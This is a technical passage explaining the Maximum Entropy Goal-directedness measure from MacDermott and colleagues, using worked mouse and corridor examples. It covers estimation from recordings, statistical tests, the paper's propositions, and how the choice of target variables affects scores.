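Two policies with the same expected utility therefore have the same score. The lopsided mouse, which does better on the left than on the right, scores 0.193, the same as the mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time on both sides. But its causal entropy of 0.337 is 0.357 below the maximum, so someone who knew its exact habits could predict its moves better than a uniform guess by that amount. The goal of getting cheese accounts for 0.193 of this, and the difference between left and right accounts for the remaining 0.164. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable,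 but its score for cheese is zero because it gets the cheese only half of the time.

An evaluator who can model the environment needs only the system's average utility u, not how it acts in each state, because Algorithm 1 can find β from u alone and the final score is βu − F(β) plus the maximum entropy. Known-utility MEG in an MDP is therefore a rescaling of performance. It adds information about how hard that performance is to achieve without trying, but not about how the system achieved it.

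The result can fail outside MDPs, as it does for the forgetful decision-maker described earlier, which succeeds if its two moves match. If it always goes right on the first move and goes right 80 percent of the time on the second, it succeeds with probability 0.8. The best predictor in the set assigns probability 0.9 to going right at each move and succeeds with probability 0.82. Matching the expected utility therefore doesn't give the best prediction here, and the score depends on more than u.

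### Checking the formula on the corridor

The corridor tests the calculation on two decisions, each between two actions. A policy that goes right 95 percent of the time at every move succeeds with probability 0.9025, and the highest causal entropy at that success rate is 0.427. The maximum entropy for the two decisions is 2 log 2 = 1.386, so the score is 1.386 − 0.427 ≈ 0.960, where the last digit differs because of rounding.

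Definition 3.2 gives the same answer directly. The best predictor assigns probability 0.935 to moving right first, and the observed policy's first move has an expected log probability of −0.201 under this predictor. The second move contributes −0.191 from runs that began with a move right and −0.035 from the others, where the predictor assigns each move probability 0.5. The total is −0.427, compared with −1.386 for a uniform guess.

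The observed policy has a causal entropy of 0.397 nats, so someone who knew it exactly could beat a uniform guess by 0.989 nats. The goal accounts for all but 0.030 nats of that gain, because it doesn't capture the policy's tendency to still head right after a first move to the left.

### The score as evidence against luck

MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. This follows from its definition as the average log of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed actions under the best goal-directed predictor divided by their probability under random choice. Over ten trials of the 80 percent mouse, the expected log ratio is 1.93, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the predictor.

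In a footnote they also connect MEG with how likely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, this connection is exact. Let N be the number of possible action sequences. A random agent follows each with probability 1/N. The soft-optimal policy follows each with probability proportional to exp(βU), and F(β) is the log of the sum of exp(βU) over all N sequences. That equals log N plus log E[exp(βU)], where the expectation is for the random agent. Since log N is also the maximum entropy, it cancels, leaving

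MEG_U(π) = max over β of (βu − log E[exp(βU)]).

Probability theorists call this expression a rate function. Cramér's theorem, as *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations* (2021) states it, concerns the average of n independent draws from the same distribution. The probability that this average reaches a given level above its mean shrinks roughly like exp(−n × rate), where the rate is the expression above. Cramér came to the problem through insurance claims, according to *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (2025). An insurer wants to know how likely average claims are to be far above their expected level. Here the question is how likely an agent choosing at random is to match the observed system's average utility over n episodes.

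In the corridor, a random agent succeeds in a quarter of its episodes. Its chance of succeeding in at least 90.25 percent of them eventually shrinks by a factor of about exp(0.960), or 2.6, with each additional episode. For a system that always succeeds, the exponent is log 4 instead of 0.960, because a random agent succeeds n times in a row with probability (1/4)^n.

The mouse has two starting states, but they are equally hard, so the result applies there too. A random mouse gets the cheese as often as a fair coin lands heads:

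| Trials | Chance of cheese in at least 80% of them | −log(chance) per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.291 |
| 100 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.213 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.196 |

The last column approaches 0.193 slowly, so exp(−n × MEG) gives the right order of decline over many trials but overstates the actual chance.

A policy can have a low MEG score even when the evidence that its success isn't luck is overwhelming. *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations* shows that the probability of getting fewer than 400 or more than 600 heads in 1,000 coin flips is at most 3.6 in a billion. That bound decays exponentially at a rate of about 0.02 per flip, which is also the MEG of a mouse that finds the cheese 60 percent of the time. After 1,000 trials, nobody could put such a mouse's success down to chance, but its score would still be 0.020, because MEG measures the evidence per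 episode and the total evidence also depends on the number of episodes.

In a random environment, luck can come from the environment as well as from the agent's choices. Suppose one button always gives a utility of 0 and another gives a utility of 1 with probability 0.5. A system that always presses the second button has an average utility of 0.5, the highest attainable, and its MEG is log 2, or 0.693. An agent that chooses at random gets a utility of 1 in a quarter of its episodes, and its chance of averaging at least 0.5 shrinks at a rate of only 0.144 per episode, because lucky rewards can make up for pressing the wrong button. In general, the rate can be lower than MEG but never higher. The likelihood-ratio interpretation still holds, because it depends on the system's actions and not on the rewards it received.

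### Estimating the score from recorded trajectories

Evaluators often have recordings of a system's behaviour but not its policy. MacDermott and colleagues propose replacing the expectation in Definition 3.2 with an average over the recorded trajectories, each of which must include what the decision-maker observed before every action. Constructing the predictors still requires a model of the environment, or the ability to run other policies in it.

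They call the result an unbiased and consistent estimate of MEG. For the mouse, it is consistent, because it approaches the true score with enough data, but it is biased. If a predictor is chosen in advance, its average log probability over the recordings is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. But Definition 3.2 takes the maximum over predictors, and the best predictor for a particular set of recordings partly fits chance patterns in them. The expected value of the estimate is therefore at least as high as the true score, and usually higher.

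One observation of the mouse makes this plain. If it went to the cheese, the best β is plus infinity, the predictor is certain of the move, and the estimated score is 0.693. If it went the other way, the best β is minus infinity and the estimate is again 0.693. Every mouse thus gets the maximum score after a single trial, including one that moves at random. The error shrinks as the recordings accumulate:

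| Trials | Average estimate, 80 percent mouse | Average estimate, random mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.198 | 0.005 |
| True score | 0.193 | 0 |

For large n the bias is about 1/(2n). In regular models, twice the log likelihood ratio between the fitted and the true parameters approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard result given in *Universal Inference* (2019). With one fitted parameter, here β, that distribution has a mean of 1, so the log likelihood over n trials is too high by one half on average, and the score per trial by 1/(2n). The bias differs when the observed policy's utility varies more or less between episodes than the best predictor's does. In the corridor and for the mouse the two variances are equal, because the only outcomes are success and failure.

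The simplest correction is to subtract 1/(2n) from the estimate. With ten trials, this reduces the average estimate for the 80 percent mouse from 0.250 to 0.200. With one trial, the corrected estimate is 0.193 for every mouse, which is correct for the 80 percent mouse but much too high for a random one.

The chi-squared approximation can also mislead someone testing whether a mouse is just lucky. Under the approximation, 2n times a random mouse's estimated score after n trials should exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. A mouse that finds the cheese in eight trials out of ten has an estimated score of 0.1927, and 20 × 0.1927 is 3.85, just over the threshold. But a random mouse has a probability of 0.109 of finding the cheese in at least eight trials or at most two, so the test would raise a false alarm more than twice as often as intended.

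In a random environment, putting the average recorded utility into the formula βu − F(β) can give the wrong score, even though only expected utility matters. Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation behind the formula need not hold in a finite sample, because the recorded transitions may not occur in exactly their true proportions. In the example with two buttons, suppose the only recording shows the system pressing the second button and winning. The average utility is 1, although no policy has an expected utility above 0.5. Algorithm 1 would keep increasing β forever, and this time the score would also grow without limit. Averaging the log probabilities of the recorded actions avoids the problem, since no log probability can exceed zero.

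### Fitting and scoring on separate data

A more reliable remedy is to choose β using half of the recordings and compute the score on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate of how far the predictor with that β beats a uniform guess. No predictor in the set can beat a uniform guess by more than MEG, so the split estimate is too low on average. For the mouse, the shortfall is about 1/(2m) when the fitting half contains a large number m of trials. Computing both estimates is worthwhile because the split one tends to be too low and the other too high.

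Suppose a mouse finds the cheese in eight of the first ten trials and seven of the next ten. Fitting the predictor to the first ten trials gives p = 0.8. Its average log probability on the next ten is 0.7 log 0.8 + 0.3 log 0.2 = −0.639, and the split score is 0.054. Fitting and scoring on all twenty trials together would give a score of 0.131.

A mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of succeeding in all of the first ten trials, which would make the fitted β infinite. A single miss in the second half would then make the score minus infinity. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the first half prevents this by making the fitted p 11/12 instead of 1.

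Splitting also provides a test that is valid for any number of trials. *Universal Inference* divides the likelihood of the second half under the fitted model by its likelihood under the hypothesis being tested, and rejects the hypothesis at level α if this ratio exceeds 1/α. For the hypothesis that the system chooses at random, the ratio is exp(m × split score), where m is now the number of scoring trials. If the system is random, the ratio has an expected value of 1, whatever β was fitted to the first half. Since the ratio is never negative, it can then exceed 20 at most 5 percent of the time. As *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) notes, the proof works for any estimator that uses only the first half, so the imaginary trials don't invalidate the test.

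Rejecting chance at the 5 percent level takes a ratio of 20, or log 20 = 3.00 nats. In the example with twenty trials, the scoring half totals only 0.54 nats, a ratio of 1.7. A predictor with exactly the right β would need about 16 scoring trials on average to reach 3.00 nats with the 80 percent mouse, so an even split needs 32 or more trials in total.

This caution reduces the test's statistical power. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio for the split likelihood ratio test*, note that the threshold can be very conservative and look for the split of the data that loses the least power. Using more of the trials for fitting gives a better β but leaves fewer to supply evidence. *Universal inference for variance components* increases power by multiplying the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate stays within the chosen level, but two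 evaluators with the same recordings may reach different verdicts.

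## What the score guarantees and what it does not

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties they think a measure of goal-directedness should have. Shifting or rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged (Proposition 3.1). The score is lowest for random choice and highest for uniquely optimal choice (Proposition 3.2), and it is zero for any utility function the decisions cannot affect (Proposition 3.3). The proofs are short and rely mostly on the definition of the maximum entropy policy set.

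### Shifting and rescaling utility

By Proposition 3.1, every policy gets the same score for a utility function U₁ as for U₂ = aU₁ + b, where a and b are constants and a is not zero. A policy with expected utility u under U₁ has expected utility au + b under U₂, so two policies tie under U₂ exactly when they tie under U₁. The most random policies in each group of tied policies are also the same, because a policy's entropy doesn't depend on utility. The two functions therefore have the same maximum entropy policy set and give each policy the same score.

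For example, if cheese is worth 10 and no cheese is worth 4, instead of 1 and −1, then a is 3 and b is 7. The best β for the 80 percent mouse falls from 0.693 to 0.231, and its score stays at 0.193.

The argument also covers a case outside the proposition, in which the mouse gets a bonus whenever the cheese is on the left, regardless of what the mouse does. The bonus raises every policy's expected utility by the same amount, so no score changes.

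Other transformations can change the score even if they preserve the order of the outcomes. Suppose a decision-maker chooses between no cheese, a small piece and a large piece, worth 0, 1 and 2. If it always takes the small piece, it does as well as random choice and scores zero. Squaring the utilities gives 0, 1 and 4. Random choice now averages 1.67, while the decision-maker still gets 1, and its score rises to 0.085. A hypothesis about what a system wants therefore has to include how much more the system wants one outcome than another.

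### Seeking and avoiding

Decision theorists normally treat the utility functions U and aU + b as equivalent only if a is positive, because a negative a reverses every preference. Proposition 3.1 shows that MEG gives them the same score even if a is negative. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time therefore scores 0.193 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as a mouse that goes to it 80 percent of the time.

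MEG can give a high score to a system that consistently works against a utility function, as well as to one that promotes it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this in a footnote, on the grounds that consistently missing the cheese is as hard to do by accident as consistently finding it. One early reader of the paper also liked the symmetry, because if the utility function represents human values, an AI that promotes those values and one that works against them should both get a high score.

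The footnote also gives a signed version of MEG for those who prefer to call the second kind of policy negatively goal-directed. This version subtracts the uniform policy's expected utility from the policy's own and multiplies MEG by the sign of the result, so the mouse that avoids cheese scores −0.193. In an MDP, the best β has the same sign, so reporting β along with the score already gives the direction.

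Seeking and avoiding an outcome are equally hard for the mouse, but this is not true in every problem. In the corridor, only one of the four paths ends two squares to the right. A decision-maker that always ends there scores log 4, or 1.386, while one that never does scores only log(4/3), or 0.288, because random choice also misses that square three times out of four.

### The lower and upper bounds

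MEG is at least zero and at most Σ log |dom(D)|, the log of the number of available actions, summed over the decisions (Proposition 3.2). This upper limit is 0.693 for the mouse and 1.386 for the corridor.

MEG is never negative because the maximum entropy policy set always includes the uniform policy. No policy has higher entropy, so the uniform policy is the most random one at its own level of expected utility. MEG measures how much better the best predictor in the set does than a uniform guess, and the uniform policy does as well as that guess.

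The first proof of this bound was wrong. The same early reader objected that an expected log probability has no lower limit, since an overconfident forecast can score minus infinity. MacDermott agreed, but thought the proposition was still true and replaced the proof. The paper now uses the argument above, in which bad predictors don't affect the bound because a predictor that scores zero is always available.

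Under the proposition, the uniform policy scores exactly zero, but the printed proof shows only that its score is at least zero. The proof also needs the fact, illustrated by the earlier coin example, that no forecast has a higher expected log probability than the true probabilities. The uniform guess is therefore the best possible forecast of a uniform policy, so the policy's score cannot exceed zero.

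The upper bound holds because no log probability exceeds zero, so a predictor can improve on the uniform guess by at most the gap between the uniform guess's log probability and zero. A unique optimal policy reaches this limit. Every decision problem of this kind has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so a unique optimal policy must be deterministic. It is also the only policy with its expected utility, so it belongs to the set of predictors, and it predicts its own actions with certainty. The same argument applies to a unique worst policy.

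### When there are several optimal policies

An optimal policy is guaranteed the maximum score only if it is the unique optimal policy. Many problems have several, and then an optimal policy may score lower. This made the reader uneasy, but MacDermott replied that it should score lower. Following the only optimal policy is strong evidence of a goal, while following one of many is weaker evidence because it is more likely to happen by accident. If the utility function is constant, every policy is optimal, and nobody would want to give them all the maximum score.

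In a deterministic MDP with a fixed starting state, if K of the N possible action sequences are optimal, a policy that always follows one of them scores log(N/K). Suppose a decision-maker moves left or right twice, remembers its first move, and gets a utility of 1 if the moves match. Two of the four sequences are optimal, so always going right scores log 2, or about 0.693, which is half the maximum of log 4. If the utility is constant, every sequence is optimal and the score is zero.

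A unique optimal policy is sufficient for the maximum score but not necessary. The corridor has many optimal policies, because they can differ in what they would do after a first move to the left. An optimal policy never makes that move, so its score is still 1.386. An optimal policy gets the maximum score as long as all optimal policies act the same way in the situations they actually reach.

Even that can be harmless outside MDPs. The forgetful decision-maker described earlier also needs matching moves, but its only optimal policies are to always go right or always go left. Both belong to the maximum entropy policy set, and each predicts its own moves perfectly, so going right twice now scores 1.386. This is double the previous score for the same moves and utility, because the decision-maker has a worse memory.

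### Whether doing better always raises the score

The reader also wondered whether a nearly optimal policy would score nearly as high as an optimal one. MacDermott recalled, without giving a proof, that as expected utility rises, MEG falls until the level of the uniform policy and rises after it. This is true in an MDP, where it follows from the formula for MEG in terms of expected utility.

MEG is the ceiling minus h(u), where h(u) is the highest causal entropy of any policy with expected utility u. The proof requires h to be concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Two policies can be mixed by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one, before each episode to decide which to follow. In an MDP, some single policy visits every state and takes every action there as often as this mixture does. Its expected utility is therefore the mixture's, which is a weighted average of the original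 two. Its causal entropy is at least the weighted average of theirs, because someone who predicts the actions without seeing the coin is at least as uncertain as someone who sees it. If the original policies have the highest causal entropy at their levels of expected utility, then h at any level in between is at least the weighted average of h at those two levels, so h is concave.

Let u₀ be the expected utility of the uniform policy. A policy can match the uniform policy's entropy only by choosing uniformly in every state it reaches, so h peaks only at u₀. Suppose u₀ < u₁ < u₂. Then h(u₁) is at least a weighted average of h(u₀) and h(u₂), and since h(u₀) is the larger of these, h(u₁) must be greater than h(u₂). The policy with expected utility u₂ therefore has the higher score. By the same argument, below u₀ the score rises as expected utility falls.

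The slope of the score with respect to expected utility is the best β, which is 0.693 for the 80 percent mouse. Raising that mouse's success rate by one percentage point adds 0.02 to its expected utility, and so adds about 0.693 × 0.02, or 0.014 nats, to its score. The slope grows without limit as the success rate approaches 100 percent, but nearly optimal policies still get nearly the optimal score. The score is 0.637 at 99 percent success, 0.685 at 99.9 percent and 0.693 at 100 percent.

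When an evaluator combines recordings from several systems, the score for the combined recordings can be lower than the average of the separate scores, but never higher. Suppose one mouse always goes to the cheese and another always runs from it. Each scores 0.693. If the evaluator mixes equal numbers of their trials, the success rate is 50 percent and the score is zero.

Outside MDPs the rule can fail. Suppose the forgetful decision-maker always goes right first and then moves left or right with equal probability. Its moves match half the time, which is no better than chance, yet its MEG is 0.262. The best predictor gives going right a probability of 0.75 on each move, which forecasts the first move well but the second poorly. The signed version would give zero because the policy has the same expected utility as the uniform policy.

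### Utilities that the decisions cannot affect

Under Proposition 3.3, every policy scores zero when no arrow or chain of arrows leads from a decision to the variables that determine the utility. Changing the policy then has no effect on expected utility, so only one level is attainable. The most random policy at that level is the uniform policy, which is therefore the only predictor in the set, and it predicts no better than a uniform guess.

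For example, suppose the utility is 1 when the cheese is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, its moves match the cheese's position perfectly. But the mouse doesn't choose where the cheese is, so its score for this utility is zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard use several variations on the mouse example to argue that the behavioural definition is too permissive. In one, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so walking at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that, without a qualification to the definition, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

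Definition 3.2 does not support that reading, though the informal definition they quote may, since it counts a decision as goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis of optimising a utility function predicts it well. Without cheese, the mouse's utility is −1 whatever it does, so the uniform policy is the only predictor. That policy predicts a wandering mouse as well as anything could, but MEG subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess, so the score is zero. A mouse that walks steadily to the left also scores zero.

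Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate part of this reply. They point out in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get in the empty grid. They conclude that a zero there doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, and that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But a mouse that moves at random in a grid with cheese also scores zero, so the natural reading is that no behaviour in the empty grid gives any evidence of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this doesn't show the goal is absent. A hungry mouse might search an empty grid thoroughly, and no score for getting cheese would reflect that.

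In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Proposition 3.3 might not apply here, because a modeller could represent the two moves as leading to different states with the same utility. The diagram would then contain a path of arrows from the decision to the utility, which the proposition as stated does not cover. But the proof uses the absence of such a path only to show that all policies have the same expected utility, and here they do, however the diagram is drawn. The modeller's choice would matter only if the two states had different utilities, which would be a different hypothesis about what the mouse wants.

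A more serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only utilities on which the decisions have no effect at all. Suppose the mouse sees a sign pointing to the side where any cheese would be, but there is cheese in only one trial in a thousand, and the mouse can't tell which. Following the sign has an expected utility of −0.998, compared with −1 for going the other way. This difference is a thousand times smaller than in the original example, but making β a thousand times larger compensates for that. A mouse that always follows the sign therefore scores 0.693, as much as if the cheese were always there. If the cheese never appears, the score drops to zero. Because MEG doesn't depend on the scale of utility, it can give the same score to a system with great influence over an outcome and one with hardly any.

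### Rewriting the list of decisions and actions

None of the three propositions guarantees that the score stays the same when the modeller divides up behaviour differently. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on whether a decision has two possible values or many.

The simplest change is to add a decision unrelated to the goal. Suppose the model also records whether the mouse flicks its tail left or right after it moves. The flick has no effect on whether the mouse gets the cheese, so every predictor in the set gives both directions equal probability. The new decision adds nothing to the score, even if the mouse always flicks its tail the same way, but it doubles the ceiling from 0.693 to 1.386. A perfect mouse's score falls from 100 percent of the ceiling to 50 percent, and with ten such decisions it would be 9 percent.

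Splitting one action into two changes the score. Suppose the modeller lists three actions, which are left, right starting with the left paw, and right starting with the right paw. A perfect mouse has one correct action when the cheese is on the left and two when it is on the right. The most random perfect policy chooses between those two with equal probability, which gives an average entropy of ½ log 2, or 0.347. The uniform policy now has an entropy of log 3, or 1.099, so the perfect mouse's score rises from 0.693 to 0.752.

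A random mouse still gets the cheese half of the time, because it now succeeds in one third of the trials with the cheese on the left and two thirds of those with the cheese on the right. The task is no harder on average, but the score rises because MEG averages logarithms. Finding the cheese on the left now counts as log 3 instead of log 2, a gain of 0.405, and finding it on the right counts as log(3/2), a loss of only 0.288.

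Duplicating an action can even raise a score from zero. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and a mouse goes each way half of the time. With one action for each direction, it scores zero. If going right is listed as two actions, a uniform guess gives a two-thirds probability of going right, so the mouse seems to be avoiding the cheese slightly, and it scores 0.059. The mouse's behaviour is the same, but the score changes because a uniform guess depends on which actions the modeller lists separately.

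Some ways of rewriting a problem don't change the score. In the corridor, a modeller could replace the two moves with a single choice among the four possible paths. The ceiling would still be log 4, and each policy would keep its score, because in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state the score depends only on the expected utility and the utilities of the possible action sequences. The score may change if chance events occur between decisions and the decision-maker can respond to them.

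### Comparing scores between problems

Larger decision problems also allow higher scores because, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, they offer more opportunities to see evidence of a goal. If one episode consists of 100 separate trials with the cheese, a mouse that succeeds 60 percent of the time scores 2.01, nearly three times as much as a perfect mouse with only one trial.

It is therefore safest to compare raw scores only between policies with the same environment, observations, decisions, list of actions and utility function (up to shifting and rescaling). Within one MDP, a higher score then means that the policy's performance is further from chance, whether better or worse.

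Dividing by the ceiling looks like an obvious way to compare different problems, but the tail and the duplicated action show why it doesn't work. For a policy that does better than chance, a better denominator is the score of an optimal policy in the same problem:

| Version of the mouse's problem | Ceiling | Perfect mouse | 80 percent mouse | Perfect mouse as share of ceiling | 80 percent mouse as share of perfect mouse |
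|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 100% | 28% |
| With a tail flick | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 50% | 28% |
| With "right" listed twice | 1.099 | 0.752 | 0.215 | 68% | 29% |
| 100 trials per episode | 69.3 | 69.3 | 19.3 | 100% | 28% |

The share in the last column barely changes, although the duplicated action shows that it is not exactly invariant either. An optimal policy gets 100 percent however easy the task is, so the share discards the information about difficulty that the raw score contains. It is also undefined when the decisions can't affect the utility, because the raw score and the optimal policy's score are then both zero. An evaluator comparing two different problems should report both scores.

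## Scoring when the utility function is unknown

An evaluator may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing which one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that seems to be influencing its users' preferences, though it is unclear in what direction. They score the system against every utility function in some class and keep the highest score. The result depends heavily on the class, and if the class is too broad, anything predictable scores highly.

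### From one utility function to a class

A parametric-utility CID (Definition 4.1) is a set of causal influence diagrams that differ only in how their utility variables depend on the rest of the model. For the mouse, one diagram might assign a utility of 1 to getting the cheese, and another to ending up on the left.

Definition 4.2 pools the predictors. The maximum entropy policy set for a class contains the most random policy or policies for every utility function in the class, at every level of expected utility attainable under that function. Definition 4.3 then gives the score:

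MEG of π for a class = max of MEG_U(π) over all utility functions U in the class.

Choosing the best predictor from the pooled set gives the same score. Adding a utility function to the class can raise a policy's score but never lower it, so there is no penalty for trying many hypotheses.

### Choosing target variables

Definition 4.4 covers the case in which the evaluator has no list of candidate goals. The evaluator chooses a set of target variables and considers every utility function that depends only on their values. The evaluator therefore has to decide which variables the goal may concern, but not which values of those variables the system prefers.

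For the mouse, the natural target is T, whether it gets the cheese. A utility function over T consists of two numbers, one for cheese and one for no cheese. Shifting and rescaling these numbers doesn't affect the score, so the score depends only on whether the first number is higher than, lower than or equal to the second. That leaves three utility functions. The first two give the same score, because MEG treats seeking and avoiding the cheese alike, and the third always gives zero. The 80 percent mouse therefore scores 0.193 over T, the same as when the evaluator knew the utility function.

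Adding S, the side the cheese is on, changes the verdict for some mice:

| Mouse | Score over T | Score over S and T |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on either side | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Succeeds 95% of the time on the left, 65% on the right | 0.193 | 0.270 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.693 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half of the time, so its behavior looks random when judged only by T, whether it gets the cheese. But a utility function over both T and the cheese's position can assign 1 to getting cheese that is on the left and to missing cheese that is on the right, and 0 to the other two combinations. Always going left is the only optimal policy for that function, so the mouse gets the maximum score.

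The mouse in the third row succeeds 80 percent of the time on average, so its score over T is 0.193. With S included, a utility function can value cheese differently on each side, and the best one values cheese on the left 4.8 times as much as cheese on the right. The predictor then succeeds 95 percent of the time on the left and 65 percent on the right, as the mouse does. The mouse's average entropy is 0.423, so the score is 0.693 − 0.423 = 0.270. The mouse might just have poor sight on its right side, so this doesn't establish that it prefers cheese on the left.

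The earlier mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60 percent of the time when it is on the right. Its behaviour on the left requires an infinite β, which would make its behaviour on the right either certain or, if it were indifferent there, an even split. No utility function over S and T therefore fits both sides. As the value of cheese on the left grows without limit, the score approaches 0.357 but never reaches it, so the "maximum" in Definition 4.3 is actually a least upper bound.

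The targets must include something that the decisions affect. Every mouse scores zero if S is the only target, because the mouse's decisions don't affect S. Adding more variables is allowed, but it makes estimates from recordings less reliable. After 100 trials, a random mouse's estimated score averages about 0.005 if T is the only target and about 0.010 if the targets are S and T, because the predictor then has to fit two success rates instead of one.

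### Instructions as targets

Some systems pursue whatever goal they are given. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) calls their policies goal-conditioned because their actions can depend on the requested goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG fully measures the goal-directedness of these systems only if the instruction is one of the target variables.

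Suppose a robot fetches whatever its owner requests, which is cheese half of the time and water the other half. If the only target is the item fetched, the robot scores zero, because it brings each item equally often and no preference between them predicts its choices better than chance. If the targets are the instruction and the item, it scores 0.693. With these same targets, a robot that obeys 90 percent of the time scores 0.368.

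Leaving the instruction out of the utility function can also suggest the wrong goal. If the owner requests cheese 95 percent of the time, a perfectly obedient robot scores 0.495 when utility depends only on the item. It looks like a robot whose goal is to fetch cheese and that occasionally fails, even though it follows every instruction.

However, a high score over both variables is not evidence of obedience. A robot that always fetches the wrong item also scores 0.693, as does one that ignores its owner and always fetches cheese. To measure obedience, an evaluator should use a known utility function that assigns 1 when the item matches the instruction and 0 when it doesn't, and check that the best β is positive. When the utility function is unknown, the evaluator should at least report which function gave the highest score.

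### Outcomes on the way to a goal

A system that wants some final outcome usually has to control other things first. Theorem 4.1 describes when this control shows up in the score. Let D be the decisions, T any set of final outcomes and M a set of intermediate outcomes. If M separates D from T, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_M(D).

"Separates" must be read as a condition on the graph, meaning that M blocks every path between D and T, including paths through a common cause. (A path is already blocked at a variable where two of its arrows meet, unless M contains that variable or something it affects.) The theorem's symbol for separation can also mean statistical independence, but the theorem would be false under that reading. Suppose the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always goes left. The mouse's move never varies, so it is statistically independent of everything, including whether the mouse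 gets the cheese. The theorem would then apply with the weather as M, and would imply that the mouse's score over T, which is 0.693, is no greater than its score over the weather, which is zero.

The proof turns any utility function over T into an equivalent one over M. Given U_T, define the utility of each intermediate outcome m as the average utility of what follows it:

U_M(m) = Σ P(t | m) · U_T(t), summed over the final outcomes t.

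Since M blocks every path from the decisions to T, the probabilities P(t | m) are the same for every policy. Averaging U_M over the intermediate outcomes therefore gives

E_π[U_M] = Σ P_π(m) Σ P(t | m) · U_T(t) = E_π[U_T]

for every policy π. The two utility functions rank all policies identically and have the same maximum entropy policy set. Every predictor available over T is therefore available over M, where there may be others besides, so the best predictor over M is at least as accurate. (The printed proof gets the final inclusion between the two sets backwards, but its argument supports the correct direction.)

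For example, the decision-maker in the corridor ends two squares left of its starting square, back on it, or two squares to the right, and reaches its goal only in the last case. The end square separates its moves from the goal. The policy that goes right 95 percent of the time scores 0.960 over "goal reached", as calculated earlier, and 0.989 over the end square.

The difference comes from the utility of the middle square, which is the only free number once the far left square is fixed at 0 and the far right square at 1. Setting it to 0 gives the original goal and a score of 0.960, while setting it to 1 lowers the score to 0.273. The score is highest, at 0.989, when the middle square's utility is exactly one half, so that utility increases steadily from left to right. The policy still goes right after a wrong first move, which makes sense if being further right is always better but is unexplained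 if only reaching the far right square matters.

The theorem can fail if any path is left unblocked. A mouse that always gets the cheese has to control which side it ends up on, but it scores zero with respect to that side because it ends up on the left and right equally often. The theorem doesn't apply here because the cheese's position affects both the mouse's move and the outcome, which creates a path that bypasses the mouse's final position. So if what a system needs varies with the circumstances, it can control an intermediate variable on the way to its goal without appearing to have any goal concerning that variable.

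MacDermott and colleagues conclude that any agent with a goal for next week must also count as having one for tomorrow. This holds only if "tomorrow" covers everything about that day through which today's decisions could affect next week. A single fact, such as whether the mouse is near a lever, will rarely be enough. The decisions must also come before tomorrow's state, since a later decision could affect next week without affecting tomorrow's state.

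Under those conditions, an evaluator doesn't have to follow a system for years to detect a long-term goal, because the system's decisions must score at least as highly over the next complete state as over anything later. A low score over that state therefore rules out a high score over anything later. But a system that scores highly over tomorrow's state may care only about next week's, so MacDermott and colleagues call its apparent goal for tomorrow "pseudo-terminal". A high score over the next state also doesn't imply a high score over later ones. For example, a mouse that always switches on a lamp that burns out within two days scores 0.693 over tomorrow's light and zero over next week's.

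### When everything has a goal

An evaluator who allows every utility function will find a goal in any behaviour, which is a well-known problem. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates it with a creature that just twitches around. Whatever the creature does, its behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function.

For MEG, the problem appears when the targets include both the system's actions and what it observed before each one. Take any policy π for an MDP and assign each action a utility of log π(d | s), the log of the probability with which the policy takes it. Now run soft value iteration with β = 1. At the last step, the predictor chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(log π(d | s)), which is π itself. The value passed back to the previous step is the log of the sum of these probabilities, or log 1 = 0. Nothing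 therefore changes at the earlier steps, and the predictor matches π throughout. (A policy with some zero probabilities needs a limit, as with the lopsided mouse.) The score is then

Σ log |dom(D)| − H_π(D || Pa_D).

This is the maximum possible score minus the policy's causal entropy. It measures only how far the policy is from random, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

MacDermott and colleagues state the problem for actions alone, but a deterministic policy gets the maximum over its actions alone only if it always produces the same sequence of them. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is deterministic too, but it scores zero over its move because it goes each way half of the time. It gets the maximum once S is also a target. For a similar reason, they think scoring a language model over the text it outputs would not be very insightful, since that text is a record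 of the model's own actions.

The proposed remedy is to leave the actions out of the targets and use, for example, the states of an MDP. This works only if the actions can't be inferred from the states. In the mouse's problem, S and T together reveal the move, since a mouse that missed cheese on the right must have gone left. That is why always going left scored 0.693 over the pair. In the corridor, ending at either end means that both moves were in that direction, and only ending on the middle square leaves the order of the moves unknown. The 95 percent policy's score of 0.989 is its full distance from random, the same as if its actions had been targets.

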